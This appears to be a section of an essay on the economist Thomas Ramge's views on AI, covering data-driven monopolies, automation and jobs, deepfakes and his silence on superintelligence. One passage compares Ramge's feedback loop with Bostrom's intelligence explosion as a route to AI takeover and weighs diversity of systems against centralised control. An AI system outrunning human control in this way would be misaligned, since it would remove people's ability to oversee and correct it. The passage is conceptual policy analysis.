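Ramge's mechanism still fits products that learn from huge numbers of similar choices, such as search, shopping recommendations and navigation. It explains the general-purpose language models that now lead the field less convincingly. Developers first train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it public, so a company doesn't need a billion customers to start. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models of 2026, began without anything like Google's store of user data, although Ramge's reasoning implies that such newcomers should have been rare.

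They did need money and computing power. The leading models require vast numbers of specialised chips, and the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment. A data-sharing mandate would not give a start-up any of this. In 2018 Ramge listed capital, cheap computing and clever people among China's advantages, and noted that digital technology was expensive and would remain so for a while, but he considered feedback data more important.

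Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further evidence that a lead is not insurmountable. As of late 2026, the best of them are months behind the best closed models. A new firm can build on one of these instead of starting from nothing, as B had to in the translation example. It still has to pay for computers and find customers, and it depends on other companies continuing to give their models away.

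Feedback data may become more important again. Whenever a programmer keeps or rejects code written by an AI system, the system's developer gets useful feedback, and the most popular systems generate the most of it. For now, a handful of companies dominate AI, much as Ramge expected, but chips and capital explain this at least as well as feedback data does.

### Concentrated power and machine takeover

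Ramge treats monopolies and machine takeover as competing for public attention, but his account of monopoly resembles Bostrom's intelligence explosion. In both, each improvement makes the next one easier, and the leader pulls further ahead of everyone else. If the feedback effect is as strong as Ramge believes, it provides a mechanism by which a single project could outrun the rest of the world, which Robin Hanson found missing from Bostrom's argument.

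The main difference is that Ramge's loop depends on customers, so it can go no faster than people use the product, whereas Bostrom's eventually runs without people. Ramge can accept the slower loop without accepting the faster one, but doing so makes it harder to dismiss the general idea of a system that gets better because it is already good.

Ramge wants data to be shared to preserve a diversity of AI systems. Diversity could also help against an AI takeover, since no single badly chosen goal would govern all the systems. But sharing data and models widely gives more developers the means to build something dangerous, and close rivals have less time for safety tests. Someone who fears a takeover above all might therefore prefer a few developers under strict government control. Ramge would presumably find that alarming, because it could put the most powerful AI in the hands of government,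 whose misuse of it he fears most.

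## Jobs, deepfakes and Ramge's view after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Ramge had written his main texts on AI and before he recorded the podcast for bpb. Automation is the best topic for judging whether ChatGPT changed his mind, because he discussed it at length both before and after the release. By 2023 he was clearly more confident that people would have enough work. He has said very little about superintelligence in public since 2022, so there is almost nothing to compare with his earlier views on it.

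### Engels' pause

In the 2018 book, Ramge writes that nobody can predict whether AI will mainly destroy jobs or eventually create more than it destroys, as earlier technologies did. He starts with the Luddites, who took sledgehammers to the first mechanical looms in central England in the early nineteenth century. Productivity and national output were rising fast, but the Luddites' working conditions got worse. Higher wages and better social protection took decades to reach their children and grandchildren. The historian Robert Allen calls the stagnation of British wages from 1790 to 1840 "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about that period.

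In the long run, combine harvesters replaced farm labourers, but industry needed people to build the harvesters and later many bookkeepers and marketing experts. Optimists expected AI to repeat this, but faster and without a pause. The consultancy Accenture calculated that the American economy could grow by 4.6% a year until 2035 with AI, almost twice as fast as without it. Pessimists cited the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that about half of all US jobs were at risk. Ramge notes that other researchers strongly criticised their method, but he thinks they started a necessary debate. He considered it naive to believe that goodwill and state retraining would quickly get the people who lost out into good new jobs.

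He thinks both camps' forecasts are unreliable because nobody knows how fast AI will spread. The faster it spreads, the less time there is for people to learn new skills and for governments to adapt the welfare system. An example with invented figures shows how much the speed matters. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 office jobs, and 40,000 office workers retire or leave each year.

- If AI removes 30,000 jobs a year, employers don't have to dismiss anyone. They fill 10,000 of the 40,000 vacancies and leave the rest empty.
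- If AI removes 100,000 jobs a year, departures cover 40,000 of them and the other 60,000 people lose their jobs.

Slow automation is much easier on people who already have an office job, but it is still hard on people who want one, because three-quarters of the openings are gone.

Ramge thought politicians around the world had found few clever answers to any of this. "We are not well prepared", he wrote, for the return of what the economist David Ricardo called the machinery question.

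He was a little calmer about the professions. In the extract in bpb's journal, he says that some of the gloomier studies rest on very thin data, and that AI has to clear high hurdles before people trust its judgement. He expects salespeople, lawyers and doctors who use AI well to replace colleagues who don't. But if one lawyer with AI can do the work of three, the other two may still lose their jobs, unless cheaper advice attracts enough new clients. Ramge hopes it will, and this is quite possible, since many people can't afford a lawyer now.

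By 2019 his forecast was more definite. He told The Experiment that AI would hit white-collar workers especially, and that machines would take over jobs that had seemed safe, as blue-collar workers had already experienced for some time.

### A shortage of workers

The bpb podcast starts from Marc-Uwe Kling's satirical *QualityLand* novels, and the interviewer asks Ramge whether the kind of mass unemployment they depict is realistic. Ramge thinks it unlikely. He says that twenty years of digitisation and progress in machine learning had not reduced the number of jobs. Germany lacked both highly qualified and unskilled workers, and he puts unemployment in the United States at about 3%. If anything, he says, automation is too slow, and he wants to know when computers and robots will finally reduce people's work instead of adding to it.

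Ramge doesn't mention Engels' pause, but he says society must offer training and decent alternatives to people whose jobs disappear. He considers it more urgent, though, to free people from routine work so that they can do something more useful. He has also become less worried about the welfare system. In 2018 he feared it might not adapt in time. In 2023 he calls an unconditional basic income a charming idea with mixed experimental results, and thinks Germany may not need one because it already has safety nets, even if they have weaknesses.

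It was reasonable for Ramge, who had been unsure, to become less worried, because machines improved between 2018 and 2023 and the jobs did not disappear. But ChatGPT had not been available for long, so the employment figures could hardly reflect it yet. As he warned in his own 2018 book, data from the past allow halfway reliable forecasts only as long as nothing fundamental changes.

In the podcast, Ramge sees a considerable push in AI but "nothing fundamentally new", and points out that people have had such hopes for it several times before. Neither he nor the interviewer mentions ChatGPT by name. He hedges on the long term, saying we will know in 20 or 30 years whether Kling's scenario was plausible.

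### Creativity and care

Ramge has another reason for optimism besides the employment figures. Work would run out, he argues, only if AI automated most of our lives and people also became less creative or lost the wish to make new things. He doubts that people will change in this way. He thinks they will use the time and money that automation frees up to invent things, which will create work that only humans can do.

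The weak point in this argument is "only humans". People could work as bookkeepers in the industrial age because machines such as combine harvesters couldn't keep books. If machines can learn new jobs about as quickly as people invent them, human creativity still produces new work, but employers don't have to give that work to humans. Ramge assumes that machines will stay behind in creative tasks and says, for example, that they won't write really good texts in the foreseeable future. That was a common view. In the same 2018 issue as Ramge's extract, Ulrich Eberl listed researchers, designers and artists among those whom AI would hardly affect. After the mathematical proofs of 2026, it is at least questionable whether researchers belong on that list.

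Ramge's argument about care is stronger. He says that chatbots can pretend to be your friend but that simulated empathy is not real empathy, and he feels sorry for people who think their best friend could be a robot or an AI. He expects work with patients, old people and people with dementia to become more important as routine office work loses value. Frey partly agrees. In the Convoco podcast *Will AI surpass human intelligence?*, he expects software to copy human social intelligence online more and more, but strongly suspects that this will only "put a premium on in-person communication".

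Ramge is probably right that simulated empathy is not real empathy. But whether carers and teachers keep their jobs depends on what somebody is willing to pay for. A health insurer might decide that a patient chatbot is good enough for lonely pensioners, and some pensioners might prefer it to nobody. Ramge reasons similarly when he defends teaching software for poor children and tells readers not to lament that human teachers would be nicer. A premium on human contact benefits the people who provide it, but some people won't be able to afford it.

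### Did the 2013 forecast fail?

At the end of the podcast, Ramge brings up Frey and Osborne again. He says their study predicted that AI and data-rich systems could automate 50% of the work people do in America, and he is glad that didn't happen. He wants people to check what futurologists said ten years ago.

The word "could" in his own summary is important, however. Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations by how easily computers could take over their tasks. They put 47% of US jobs in the high-risk group, meaning that automation was technically possible within perhaps a decade or two. They did not estimate how many of these jobs would disappear, since that also depends on wages, laws and what customers will accept.

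Ramge is therefore right about one thing. Anyone who read the study in 2013 and expected half of America to be out of work by 2023 was wrong. But the study's own period runs until about 2033, and its claim is about what machines can do. AI systems can now do far more of the office work on Frey and Osborne's list than they could in 2023, so that claim has started to look better since Ramge dismissed it. (One can fairly complain that a forecast with "could" and "perhaps" in it is very hard to refute at all.)

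### What employment figures can miss

Low unemployment in 2023 shows that work had not run out, but in 2019 Ramge had expected AI to hit white-collar workers especially. The shortages he lists in the podcast are of craftsmen, good teachers and carers for people with dementia, and a country can be short of carers and still have too many clerks.

Office jobs can also disappear without any layoffs, as in the slow version of the earlier example. This happens without a revolt and doesn't show up in layoff statistics, but young people can't get hired. When the podcast interviewer asks what a 16-year-old should learn, Ramge answers that he isn't worried about young people because they are curious, and that they should learn whatever interests them. That is good general advice, but it won't help much if firms stop recruiting beginners.

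Employment figures also measure jobs, not wages. During Engels' pause, output grew quickly while wages stood still, so plentiful jobs in 2023 don't rule out a new pause.

### Spam and deepfakes

Ramge also expects people to adapt to deepfakes, which are fake recordings of real people made with AI. Some fear that deepfakes could destroy democracies, but he tells bpb that we quickly learn not to believe them and that the effect soon wears off. He compares them to spam, which he says made up 80% of all emails ten years earlier, before engineers found ways to reduce it.

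Ramge sounded more worried in 2019, when he warned about populist movements. The two statements are compatible, because deepfakes are only one tool of manipulation among many. Still, manipulation was one of the three dangers he had ranked above superintelligence, and by 2023 he was noticeably less worried about at least this form of it.

Comparing deepfakes to spam is rather optimistic. People usually recognise spam, and each message they mark gives the filter another example to learn from, the same feedback loop that Ramge describes in search engines. Someone who falls for a good deepfake may never find out, and then neither the viewer nor any filter learns from the mistake.

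If people can't tell which recordings are fake, learning to distrust deepfakes also means distrusting genuine recordings. Suppose a voter sees 100 political clips, ten of which are fake. Someone who believes none of them avoids being fooled by the ten fakes but also rejects 90 genuine clips. Dishonest politicians would benefit, since they could dismiss a real recording as a fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend".

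Ramge could still be right that the effect of deepfakes wears off. But it is hard for people to get used to deepfakes if nobody tells them when they have seen one. Spam became less of a problem because engineers built filters, not because people became wiser. The equivalent for deepfakes would be reliable labels or detection software, which campaigns and platforms would have to use.

### Superintelligence after 2022

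None of Ramge's known statements from 2023 to 2026 addresses existential risk from AI. He says in the podcast that he doesn't believe in "the dystopia", but he means the world of Kling's novels, with its unemployment and pushy machines. He comes closest to discussing a takeover when he asks whether we trust ourselves to use machines for our benefit or believe that they will oppress and manipulate us. He obviously prefers the first answer, but his remark is about self-confidence, and it would be a stretch to read a view on superintelligence into it.

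The gap may exist because Ramge's episode was about robots and work, and the series had already covered AI in general in another episode, bpb's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The question in that episode's subtitle is whether AI is a tool or a new god, and the guest was the journalist Eva Wolfangel.

Ramge doesn't appear to have commented publicly, in *brand eins* or elsewhere, on the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months, partly for fear of losing control. The 2024 edition of *Mensch und Maschine* that Zweiffel reviewed still has the chapter on his doubts about superintelligence. This suggests that Ramge was content to let the argument stand, but a reissue is weak evidence of his current views.

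He also hosts the podcast of SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation. The episode *#85 Johannes Otterbach* covers whether and when artificial superintelligence is coming. *#100 Joscha Bach* (2025) discusses whether AI can develop consciousness and what it will never be able to do. *Special* (2025), recorded with researchers at a conference in Copenhagen, covers their views on the "Artificial General Intelligence craze".

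The word "craze" comes from an episode description that the agency may have written, so it may not be Ramge's own, though its sceptical tone would fit his views in 2018 well. The questions he asks as host don't necessarily reveal his opinions either. They do show that by 2024 he was treating superintelligence as a subject to discuss with an expert.

Another episode from December 2025 is about the agency's plan to raise and spend three billion euros on three European "frontier labs", which would build the most advanced AI. SPRIND says the episode covers where the next frontier lies, how Europe could overtake the United States and China, and why the agency is spending so much. Someone who had come to fear a takeover would probably also ask whether the world needs three more such labs. SPRIND doesn't list that question, though Ramge may have asked it.

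His recent books are about longer lives, geopolitical risks for companies, and geoengineering (the deliberate cooling of the planet) rather than AI. The geoengineering book, *Dimming the Sun* (2025), deals with climate change, which he said in 2019 was more likely than AI to end humanity. His choice of subject fits that view, though he may have had other reasons for it.
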